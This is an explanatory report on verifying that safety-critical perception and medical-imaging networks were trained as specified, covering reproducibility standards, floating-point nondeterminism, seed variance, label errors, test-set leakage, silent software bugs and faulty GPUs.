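# Verifying that safety-critical machine learning was trained as specified, in driving perception and medical imaging

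## How a perception or imaging model is made, and who answers for it

In machine learning, engineers make software by collecting examples of a task and letting a program adjust a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Vehicle makers use it to find pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and medical device makers use it to mark possible tumours on scans. Engineers call the adjusting *training*, the numbers *weights*, and the weights together with the formula that uses them a *model*. The models discussed here are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour comes from its training run, so a mistake or an undeclared change in that run can alter what the model does on the road or in the clinic.

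Verifying training means establishing, with evidence, that a particular model came from the training run its documents describe. Whether the documented plan was good and whether the finished system is safe are separate questions. A team can follow a bad plan exactly and get a bad detector. An engineer can also add images to a run without telling anyone and get a better network than the plan would have produced, in which case the product may be safer even though its documents are wrong.

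*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include collision avoidance in cars and diagnostic imaging in hospitals. Safety is a matter of degree, and engineers count a system as safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is.

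### From collected images to a released file

SMIRK is a useful driving example because its makers published nearly everything about it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which brakes to avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads, and presents its full safety argument. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies the object from the camera image, and the system brakes if it is a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever putting it in a real vehicle. The radiology example is a network that marks suspected tumours on scans and was developed on images from one university hospital.

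Building a perception or imaging model begins with images. The SMIRK team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes in which one of eight human figures walks across or along the road, and they varied the speed, angle and distance. They added 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. Sampling the camera ten times a second produced about 185 GB of images and accompanying data.

Each image then needs a *label*, the answer that the network should give. In SMIRK, labelling takes almost no work because the simulator already has the position of every pedestrian it draws. A script converts that position into a line of text with the object's class and the centre, width and height of a box around it. With real footage, a person has to draw the box, and the National Academies committee warns that a missing box, a badly placed one or a wrong class can damage performance. Scans are even harder to label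 because the truth about a patient is often not visible in the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the best available stand-in for that truth the *reference standard*. Two radiologists may outline the same lesion differently, and training uses whichever outline is recorded. When the reference standard comes from clinicians' opinions, the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that the maker state how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what they saw, how the maker settled disagreements and how much the clinicians varied.

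The developers next divide the labelled images. They use *training data* to adjust the network's weights and *validation data* to choose settings during development. They keep *test data* out of development so that they can measure how the network handles new images. The SMIRK team used three human figures in the development images, two others in the developers' own tests, and another three, including the only child, in a final check by other engineers. About 80% of the development images went to training and the rest to validation. The team kept frames from the same video together, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a network trained on one would score misleadingly well on the next. For a similar reason, the FDA draft recommends that test images for medical devices generally come from different sites than the development images.

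Then the training proper. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, a published design with about 7.5 million weights, and the team began from scratch, without weights from any earlier training. At each step the program takes a small group of images, a *batch*, and runs them through the network. A *loss function* scores how far the outputs are from the labels. The program then computes the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight moves the other way:

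new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The *learning rate* is a small number that sets the length of the step. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. For a batch of b images, the gradient is the average (1/b) × (∇f₁ + … + ∇f_b), where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the loss fᵢ on image i. SMIRK's batches held eight images, so a mislabeled image contributes one of the eight gradients averaged in its step, and the resulting change in the weights carries into every later step.

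One pass through all the training images is an *epoch*. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* describes the usual practice, in which the program shuffles the images at the start of each epoch and divides them into batches. The SMIRK team trained for ten epochs. Their validation set had 27,843 images, which implies about 111,000 training images and roughly 140,000 updates over the whole run. Larger runs are common. Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1.28 million photographs for 90 epochs in batches of 256 takes 450,000 updates.

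Training also depends on two things that cannot be seen in the images or the code. One is the *seed*, the starting value of the random number generator. The shuffling and the initial weights depend on it. The other is *optimizer state*. The optimizer is the part of the program that applies the update rule, and most optimizers store information from earlier updates. With momentum, for instance, the program keeps a running total of past gradients, in which older ones count for less, and uses that total to update the weights. Resuming a run from the middle therefore requires the optimizer state as well as the weights.

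A *checkpoint* is a copy of all this at one moment. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch training library, advises saving the optimizer state in a checkpoint, perhaps with the epoch number and the latest loss, and notes that the result is often two to three times the size of the model alone. But using a finished network requires only the learned weights and the code that defines its layers. SMIRK's released model is about 14 MB, or roughly two bytes for each weight, which leaves little room for anything else. The images, their order, the seed and the number of epochs all shaped the weights, but the file need not contain any of them.

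Besides its weights, a detector like SMIRK's depends on a confidence threshold. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the developers must decide how high a score counts as a detection. The SMIRK team used the validation images to set the threshold at 0.448, to keep false alarms within the permitted 0.1% per image. Raising the threshold will make the system miss more pedestrians, even if the weights stay the same.

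A *training specification* is the written definition of a training run: the data, labels, code, starting weights, settings, random seeds, numerical precision and the rule for when to stop.

### What the safety engineers' words mean

*Functional safety* is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A loose camera cable and a faulty memory chip in the braking computer are both functional safety problems. Engineers have long experience with such faults and handle them with spare components, self-checks and safe shutdowns.

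A *functional insufficiency* is a hazard that arises when nothing is broken but the system as designed does not perform well enough. The SMIRK team found two main hazards of this kind in the network. It can miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, though the driver still has a chance to brake. It can also mistake another object for a pedestrian and make the car brake hard, which may also be fatal and which the team judged the driver could not counteract. The tumour detector can also have a functional insufficiency, because training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases. If the network is moved from the university hospital to one that treats military veterans or a rural population, as in an example from the National Academies, cases that were rare may become common and raise the error rate.

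A faulty training run doesn't fit neatly into either of these two ideas. Suppose a storage error wipes out the labels on a thousand images of children. The malfunction happened in a data centre months earlier, and the car's computer now does its arithmetic correctly. On the road the result looks like an insufficiency, because the car is bad at detecting children. An investigator who examined only the car would find no fault, and might well conclude that the design needed more pictures of children, even though it had already specified them.

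The committee uses *verification* to mean checking whether engineers built the system according to its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether they built the right system for its purpose. Machine learning developers use "validation" for the repeated checks during training that guide their choice of settings. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that these checks differ greatly from an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. In its draft, the FDA tells device makers not to use the word for training or tuning. A validation *set* is therefore part of development, while validation in a safety or regulatory document normally happens after development and concerns the intended use.

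Engineers verify ordinary software against a written functional specification. A perception model is harder to verify because no one can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies committee says that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. If that is right, anyone who changes the examples also changes the specification, even if every requirements document stays the same.

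### Whose word each party takes

Even SMIRK, a research project with a single simple function, relied on work from at least five organizations. Semcon, an engineering company, led the development of the network with support from RISE, a Swedish research institute. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in building the model. The network design and training procedure came from the company Ultralytics, and the simulated images came from software made by the company ESI.

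A commercial product is likely to involve more parties. A vehicle maker may buy its camera and perception software from a component supplier, which may in turn buy its labels. TELUS Digital, a labelling contractor that works for self-driving programmes, says in its marketing document *Multi-Sensor Data Labeling and AI Data Operations* (2026) that it has more than a million annotators and linguists and produces over two billion labels a year across all its customers. Such a contractor may itself rely on other companies. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research group, of almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in several countries. Arends is writing about pay and working conditions, but the same layers separate the engineer who trains a pedestrian detector from the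 person who drew the box around the pedestrian.

Computing is often rented as well. A cloud provider owns the processors, and the customer submits a job and gets back a file. The customer can read the job's logs and see whether the loss fell, but cannot observe the computation itself, so it must trust that the machines ran correctly and that nobody else touched the data or the weights.

The last people in the chain decide whether to accept the product. An *assessor* is an engineer, ideally from outside the project, who reviews the maker's evidence. A *regulator*, such as the FDA, decides whether a device may go on sale. The device maker answers to the regulator for all the work on the device, including work by people it may never have met. The FDA draft, which the agency still listed as non-binding in July 2026, recommends that the maker describe the annotators' expertise, their instructions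 and the plan for dealing with wrong labels. It also recommends describing the model well enough for a competent practitioner "to produce an equivalent model". That is a demanding standard, but an equivalent model would still be a different model from the one the maker trained, and a reviewer who reads the description has only the maker's account of the training run.

The SMIRK verification argument depends heavily on trust that the final test images were never used in development. Infotiv's independence helps, since its engineers had no reason to make the network look good. But if a developer had let some of those images into the training set, the test score would probably have gone up, and a higher score is unlikely to make a tester suspicious.

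Makers use a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to argue that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) says the argument should also be auditable, so that an outsider can trace each claim to its support. SMIRK's case rests on 34 documents and data sets, including one log of how the team generated the images and another of how it trained the model. The training log records the network design, the data split, the ten epochs, the batch size of eight and the confidence threshold. As printed in the paper, it omits the seed, the hardware, and any digital fingerprint (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does) of the images or the finished model. These omissions matter less for a research demonstrator whose data and code anyone can download than for a manufacturer's system, whose files are usually private.

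An assessor who has the 14 MB file and the log can run the file on test images to count its errors, and can read the log to judge whether the plan was sensible. Neither check shows that the file came from the run in the log. A file from an earlier attempt, from a run that stopped after nine epochs, or from a run that used a few hundred unrecorded images would load and run in the same way. The assessor could train the network again and compare the results, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that even identical seeds do not guarantee identical results, so a mismatch would not show that the file came from a different run.

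## What it means for training to happen exactly as specified

An assessor who retrains SMIRK's network from the published log and gets slightly different weights cannot conclude much, because the log does not include a limit on how much the weights may differ. People use "trained as specified" for several different standards, and careless or dishonest training would pass some of them far more easily than others. *Training integrity* means that a model came from the run its specification describes, with nothing added, skipped or altered. To check it, a verifier needs a specification complete enough to repeat the run and a rule for deciding whether two runs match.

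### What the specification has to fix

A gap in the specification can make a training run impossible to repeat. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), a study of image models for pathology, attributes many, perhaps all, reproducibility problems to incomplete information.

For someone else to repeat training exactly, the specification also needs to name the random number generator, the library versions and usually the hardware, which are easy to overlook. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model whose training an outsider can repeat step by step and get exactly the same numbers. They had to replace the usual data loader, because it changes which examples share a batch when the number of processors changes. Recording the seed isn't enough either, because chips from different makers produce different random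 numbers from the same seed, and even chips from one maker can do so. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, drew random numbers from one seed on five NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most training arithmetic). The lists matched up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 the list from one older card differed from the rest.

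A specification may also contain conditional rules. The OPEN-1B team's rule skipped five updates whenever the overall size of the gradient went above 5. That happened twice, so the run skipped ten of its 80,957 updates and still followed its specification. If the specification had contained no such rule and an engineer had skipped the same ten updates by hand, the weights would have been the same, but the run would have departed from its specification.

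### Four standards for a match

The strictest standard is a *bit-for-bit match*, in which every weight is the same down to the last binary digit. A verifier can test for it by comparing two short fingerprints. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) met this standard with a network that classifies heart rhythms, and independent runs on the same hardware produced files with identical fingerprints. Donaghy and colleagues also require the bits to match across different kinds of hardware. They call that *reproducibility* and use *determinism* for a computation that repeats exactly on one machine.

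A *match within tolerance* requires the weights or gradients to land within a stated distance of each other. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a method for checking training runs, restart from a checkpoint, repeat 50 updates and calculate

error = ‖repeated end − reported end‖ ÷ ‖repeated end − start‖

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0 is an exact match. An error of 1 means that the reported weights are off by as much as the whole distance the repeated stretch covered. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error among honest repeats, and for a small image network it came out anywhere from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84 the reported weights can be badly off and still pass, so "within tolerance" means little until one knows the number.

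A *typical result* is one that an honest run of the procedure could plausibly have produced. The verifier compares accuracy, loss curves or gradient statistics with those of honest runs and does not expect the weights to match.

The loosest standard is a *documented process*, which requires records showing that the team reviewed the labels, approved the settings, ran the job and filed the logs.

Each of the looser standards lets through runs that a stricter one would reject:

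| Run | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same specification on a different type of GPU | match within tolerance | bit-for-bit match |
| The same images in a different random order | typical result | match within tolerance |
| Every step signed off, but a storage fault wiped the labels of a thousand children after the last check | documented process | typical result |

Measurements by Srivastava and colleagues show why a tolerance can separate the two upper rows. The average distance between two models' weights was 1.1 when they were trained on different GPU types and 133.2 when they saw the data in a different order. A tolerance of 5 would accept pairs like those trained on different GPU types and reject pairs like those with different data orders.

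The documented process is somewhat separate from the other standards. Weights that match an honest repeat bit for bit are also within tolerance and typical, but the team may not have followed the documented process. For example, a team could skip a required second review of the labels and still produce exactly the right weights if the labels were already correct, and no comparison of weights would reveal the missing review.

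### Why two honest runs differ

*Nondeterminism* means differences between two runs of the same specification that come from hardware or software. Most of it starts with rounding. Computers store fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 cannot hold, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

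Training programs often calculate in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, and then round to FP16 to save memory and time. One might hope that this rounding would wipe out small differences. Often it does, but Srivastava and colleagues give an example where it makes them much larger. Take a = 10.02, b = 13.162813186645508 and c = 0.2:

| Order of addition | FP32 result | Rounded to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
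| (a + b) + c | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (a + c) + b | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The two results are adjacent FP32 values, about two millionths apart. Near 23, FP16 can hold only multiples of 1/64. The lower result lies exactly halfway between two of them, and ties round to the value whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 23.375. The upper result is just past halfway, so it rounds up. Rounding to FP16 therefore widens the gap by a factor of 8,192, to 1/64. In their other example, with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the FP32 results also differ but round to the same FP16 number.

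GPUs change the order of addition because they split each long sum among thousands of small parallel tasks, called *threads*, and combine the partial sums. GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so programs divide the work differently on each. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs and got 0 on one and the correct answer, 0.0020, on the other.

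Memory delays can change the order of additions even on a single chip, because a thread that finds its data in fast nearby memory finishes sooner than one that has to fetch it from further away. Some programs use *atomic* additions, in which each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. NVIDIA explains that combining the partial sums in a fixed tree instead gives the same bits every time on the same GPU, but is somewhat slower. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the software and the shape of the input fully determine the order in many GPU operations, and only the atomic ones depend on timing. PyTorch has another source of variation, an optional feature that times several methods of convolution (the main operation in many image networks) and keeps the fastest.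 The fastest method can change between runs on the same machine.

Such tiny differences can grow a great deal during training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect shrinks quickly the later the change is made. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared two runs that had the same seed but differed in a single starting weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one of them. After 128 epochs the networks disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, barely less than the 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The same change had much less effect in short runs, so a tolerance calibrated on short runs may lead a verifier to reject long runs that followed the specification.

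Deterministic execution can noticeably change results on a medical task. *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision* (2024) compared ordinary and fully deterministic execution on mammography images, using the same seed for both. Deterministic execution lowered the score by up to 2% for one seed and raised it by up to 1.4% for another.

### Changing the seed

Changing the seed changes the instructions, so it makes a different run even if the rest of the procedure stays the same. How much the resulting model differs depends heavily on what one measures.

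Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost, so the networks in each group were nearly equal by the usual measure. For each of 100 test images, Le and Cao then ran a program that tries to prove that changing any of the pixels by up to ε cannot alter the network's answer. *Certified robustness* is the share of images for which the program finds a proof, here within five minutes.

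| Networks | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy, a measure of typical distance from the average, was only 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 for the frost networks. The evidence is limited to ten seeds, one small design and images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the spread probably looks largest at values of ε where the proofs are just beginning to fail. A pedestrian detector might vary much less. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude from equal accuracy that two networks are alike.

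Research on perception and imaging gives mixed evidence on how much results vary between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) reports object detectors whose average score varied by only 0.06 to 0.15 points across three seeds. *Eddeep* (2026) reports six seeds of a network that corrects distortion in MRI scans. Their best validation losses had a standard deviation of only 0.44% of the average, but one run needed 47 epochs to start improving, while most needed 4 to 12. An average score can also hide larger variation in one class of object. *TREND* (2024) includes a driving detector for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and over five repeats its vehicle score varied by ±0.10 points and its pedestrian score by ±0.93.

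Shkolnikov's heart-rhythm networks show the widest gap of this kind. Across 20 seeds with ordinary random starting weights, the overall score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) varied by 4.1 percentage points, while the score for one uncommon rhythm disorder ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. That disorder had only 14 test cases, so a few patients can change its score substantially. But a verifier who relies on typical results has to accept the whole range, and tampering that lowered a network's score for that disorder from 0.96 to 0.78 would fall within it.

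### What integrity leaves open

A training run can have integrity without being reproducible, or the reverse. A trainer may follow the specification faithfully on hardware that gives slightly different results each time, so the run has integrity even though nobody can repeat it exactly. Another trainer may slip 200 extra images into the data folder and get identical weights on every attempt, in which case the run is reproducible but lacks integrity. A verifier who repeats that run from the trainer's own folder will find nothing wrong, so the verifier has to start from the data named in the specification.

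Integrity also does not show that the specification was good. Donaghy and colleagues state that repeating training exactly does not remove bias from a model, but does let an auditor be certain which data went in. Their model scores 50.1 on a standard set of language tests. A comparable model scores 61.5, but it had ten times as much training text and its training is harder to verify.

Integrity does not make a model safe either. Training could have followed the specification exactly for all ten of Le and Cao's digit networks, yet the best and worst differed by 83 points in certified robustness.

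### Four awkward cases

Long runs often crash. Engineering problems split the OPEN-1B run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps with the originals. The checkpoints also recorded the exact position in the data and the state of the random number generator. A resumed run that restores the full saved state can match an uninterrupted one bit for bit. Reloading only the weights loses the optimizer's running total of past gradients and perhaps the shuffled data order. The result will probably be typical, but it will fail a tight tolerance, and whether it counts as a documented process depends on what the specification said about restarts.

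Suppose next that a developer trains with fifty seeds and releases the best network. If the specification lists the winning seed, the released run can match it bit for bit, but the network's score is misleading. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of fifty lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which for the pedestrian score in *TREND* would be about two points gained by selection alone. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after the test results are in. The advantage also may not carry over to other images. When they split their test images in half, the digit networks that did well on one half also did well on the other (a correlation of at least 0.966), but for the frost networks the correlation fell as low as 0.311. If the specification had said "train fifty and keep the best on the validation images", a verifier would need evidence of all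 fifty runs and of the choice between them.

A label corrected midway is harder to handle, because the correction is an improvement. Suppose a radiologist spots a wrong outline and someone fixes it after the sixth of ten epochs. Repeating the run with either the old label file or the new one would not reproduce the original weights. In a run the size of SMIRK's, the corrected image would enter only four of roughly 140,000 updates, so the result would look typical even though the run had departed from its specification. The team can either start again with the corrected file or issue a revised specification that gives both versions of the label, the step at which they changed, and the reason. The revised specification should be clearly labeled as a revision, because the weights alone don't show whether an undeclared change was a correction or manipulation.

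The last case is a software update between two runs, for instance when a maker retrains an approved model a year later. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA's matrix library gives the same bits on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, but only within one version of the toolkit. If the specification lists versions, the second run departs from it even though the maker's own code has not changed. If the specification names only the library, both runs conform, but the specification is too loose to support a bit-for-bit comparison.

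### When nobody knows the procedure in advance

All this assumes that a specification exists before the run, and developers can fairly object that they rarely have one. They try a learning rate, watch the loss, change the network and try again. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a developer who has to commit at the outset must either fix a procedure before knowing whether it works or write a specification too vague to guarantee anything.

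Nguyen and colleagues propose separating exploration from the training run that someone will verify. At the start, the project fixes only what it can, such as the dataset and what the finished model must achieve. The developer then explores freely within those limits and records nothing. When a candidate looks promising, the developer posts a *blueprint*, a full statement of the data, network design, settings and procedure for one training run, to a ledger that makes later changes evident. The run begins only after the blueprint is posted. If the run fails the check or the model isn't good enough, the developer goes back to exploring and posts another blueprint. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues have tested the checks on networks of at most about 500,000 weights, and have not yet built the ledger.

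The separation answers the objection, but it requires a new training run for the release model, because the run that persuaded the developer took place before the blueprint existed. This is a minor expense for a network as small as SMIRK's, but for a large one it could mean paying for the most expensive run twice. The new run may also turn out worse than the old one, particularly on rare classes, and the developer will be tempted to post the same blueprint again until a good result appears. The ledger would at least show those repeated attempts.

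SciCheck verifies that a run followed its blueprint, but not how the developer arrived at that blueprint. A developer could therefore try fifty seeds privately and post only the best run. Test images could also leak into this search, which would undermine the kind of independent final check that Infotiv made for SMIRK. A safety case that relies on the test score therefore needs some record of the search, including how many candidates the team tried and which images it used to choose between them.

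## How a training run can depart from its specification

A training run can depart from its specification for five reasons: data errors, software errors, faulty hardware, shortcuts by a provider paid to do the training, and deliberate manipulation. The cause matters because two departures that make a network equally bad at detecting children may leave very different traces in the training log, and some departures leave none.

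### Wrong and missing labels

KITTI is a public collection of street images from 2012 that researchers still use to train and compare driving detectors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel it from scratch. Some annotators marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the additions are small, partly hidden or crowded together, and many lie in areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, the original labels lacked only 961 boxes, or 2.4% of the original total. Another 2,174 boxes in this group were badly placed, and 479 had the wrong class. The pedestrian labels seem to be worse, as *From Label Error Detection to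 Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of them are missing or inaccurate.

A missing box can do more harm than a badly placed one. During training, a detector treats everything outside the boxes as background. If it correctly finds a pedestrian who has no box, the loss goes up, and the update makes the network less confident about similar shapes. A badly placed box still indicates that someone is there. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) deliberately damaged labels by dropping boxes, adding false ones or shifting them. The milder of two levels of dropping removed 20% of the boxes. Missing boxes did the most damage on every dataset and with every amount of training data tested.

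Penquitt and colleagues also measured the average precision of detectors trained on the original KITTI labels. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Three detectors scored between 65 and 79 against the original labels but only about 27 against the new ones. The new labels include the "don't care" areas, so the drop does not reflect labelling mistakes alone. But general-purpose detectors not tuned on KITTI scored higher against the new labels than the old, and the best of them rose from 29 to 39. The tuned detectors had apparently learned KITTI's labelling patterns, including which objects to ignore.

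A missing box counts as a departure only if the specification requires that box. If the specification just names KITTI's published label file, a run on that file follows it, however many pedestrians lack boxes, and the fault lies in the specification. The same file would violate a specification that requires annotators to box every visible pedestrian. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which sorts labelling errors in driving data into 18 types with help from industry, traces inaccurate labels largely to unclear instructions, and an error is hard to call a departure if no written rule forbids it.

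A team could also easily train on the wrong version of a dataset. KITTI, for example, now has two sets of labels for the same images. If the specification names the new set but the training script opens the old folder, every image still loads and the loss falls as usual. However, the network learns to treat more than 20,000 objects labelled only in the new set as background. To notice the error, someone would have to count the boxes or compare fingerprints of the label files.

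Label errors do much less damage when they are scattered than when they all push the weights in the same direction, because scattered errors partly cancel when the program averages the gradients. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 10% of manually labelled medical images may carry the wrong label. In its test on photographs of the retina, a network trained with 6% of its labels wrong reached 95.93% accuracy, against 96.57% with none wrong. That is a difference of nine images in a test set of 1,400, which a change of random seed might also produce.

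Automatic labelling tends to produce consistent errors. Many public chest X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' written reports. If the software misreads a phrase, it will probably do so every time, in the labels for both the training and test images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a network trained on such labels can score well against the flawed test labels and then fail in a hospital that uses radiologists' consensus as the standard.

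### Test images in the training set

A leaked test image need not make the network any worse, but it makes the test score unreliable.

In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how near-copies of test images in the training set affect performance on a public collection of brain scans. Their network classifies single slices as one of three tumour types or "no tumour". They first removed every training image that their software matched to a near-copy in the test set, which cut the training pool from 4,955 images to 3,781. Then they built a second training set by replacing some of these clean images with near-copies of test images, keeping the same size and the same mix of tumours and viewing angles. They trained on each set with five seeds and tested on the same 995 slices every time.

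Average accuracy was 96.5% on the clean set and 2.6 points higher on the contaminated one (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2). For meningioma, one of the three tumour types, the share of cases the network found rose by 7.5 points. The test set has 303 meningioma slices, so about 23 of the 26 extra correct answers came from that class. In an earlier run on clean data, the network had labelled 20 of those 303 slices "no tumour". A hospital would want to know about this kind of error, and the leak seems to have hidden much of it.

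The true inflation may be larger, because the "clean" set may still contain other slices from patients in the test set. Huang and colleagues tried their matching software on another collection, where they knew which slices came from the same patient, and it found only 5.8% of the same-patient pairs. The public release has no patient identifiers, so nobody can check for shared patients directly. Counting near-copies doesn't reveal them reliably either, because neighbouring anatomy looks alike in different people. In a collection divided strictly by patient, 60% of the test slices still had a near-copy in training.

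Leaks of this sort often start with a script that splits the data at random by image instead of by patient. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of networks that read dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient. *MalariaNet* describes a widely used set of 27,558 blood-cell images cut from about 200 patients' slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, but studies usually split the cells at random, as the first version of the MalariaNet study did.

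### Software faults that raise no error

Many programming mistakes stop a training run with an error message, and the developer fixes them, but others let the run finish without following its specification. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 such silent errors with known causes, mostly from the public bug reports of training libraries. The developer's own code and the training framework each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical routines and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%.

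Jiang and colleagues' main example comes from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that a team trained on 384 GPUs over three and a half months in 2022. The team split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each one, and those copies were supposed to stay identical. Training also used *gradient clipping*, which shrinks an unusually large gradient before the update. Because of a bug, clipping worked on only the first GPU for the copied layers, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal. The team discovered the fault after ten days, while investigating a different problem, and spent nine more days merging the copies and limiting the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

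Simpler coding errors can also make an image network's training depart from its specification. One developer's code enlarged every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of the intended 224 by 224. The loss and accuracy still changed as they would in a normal run. Training was slower because each image had about 21 times as many pixels, but a developer may not know how long a step should take. In another case, the program never cleared the old gradient before computing the next, so each update also included the earlier gradients.

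*torchtest2* (2026) adds a bug that shuffles the images and labels separately, which in effect gives each image a random label. It also examines two collections of real bugs and places most of the silent ones in the code around the network: the data loading, the training loop, the framework and the multi-GPU support. These made up six of the nine silent bugs in one collection and 15 of 18 in the other. An assessor who reviews only the network's design would miss them.

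Mature libraries have silent faults too. *TTrace* (2025) reproduces 11 known faults in two NVIDIA libraries for large-scale training and reports three new ones, all confirmed by NVIDIA. In some, an operation received out-of-date or wrongly scaled numbers. Most of these faults involve splitting one model across many GPUs, which a detector the size of SMIRK's does not need. A small team is more at risk from faults in resizing, shuffling and label handling.

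A library bug can also make two requirements in a specification conflict. For example, a specification may require gradient clipping and also name a library release in which clipping is broken. No run can then meet both requirements. A second run on the same release will repeat the bug, so the two sets of weights may match bit for bit even though neither run clipped gradients correctly.

### Faulty chips

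*Silent data corruption* occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Nearly all the recent measurements come from language models, whose training runs are large enough for it to happen often, so the findings may not apply to image networks.

The most direct evidence comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs from the company's own clusters. Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% appeared roughly a year later. When engineers repeated the computation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs made errors every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs. The error correction built into GPU memory did not help because the errors occurred in the arithmetic.

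In one incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss suddenly jumped in at least six of the runs, at different steps in different runs, but not in others. A software bug would usually appear at the same point each time. Engineers who see such symptoms still tend to blame the software first, and often lose days or weeks as a result, according to Zheng and colleagues.

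*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much a faulty chip changes a model by comparing 15 faulty machines with healthy ones. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault. When the researchers trained a language model from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy model.

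They also adapted an existing model to several question-answering tasks. On one of these, the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right, and almost every faulty machine's model came within a percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than a change of random seed would have caused. On the one exception, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Two other machines had similar jumps, but early enough for training to recover.
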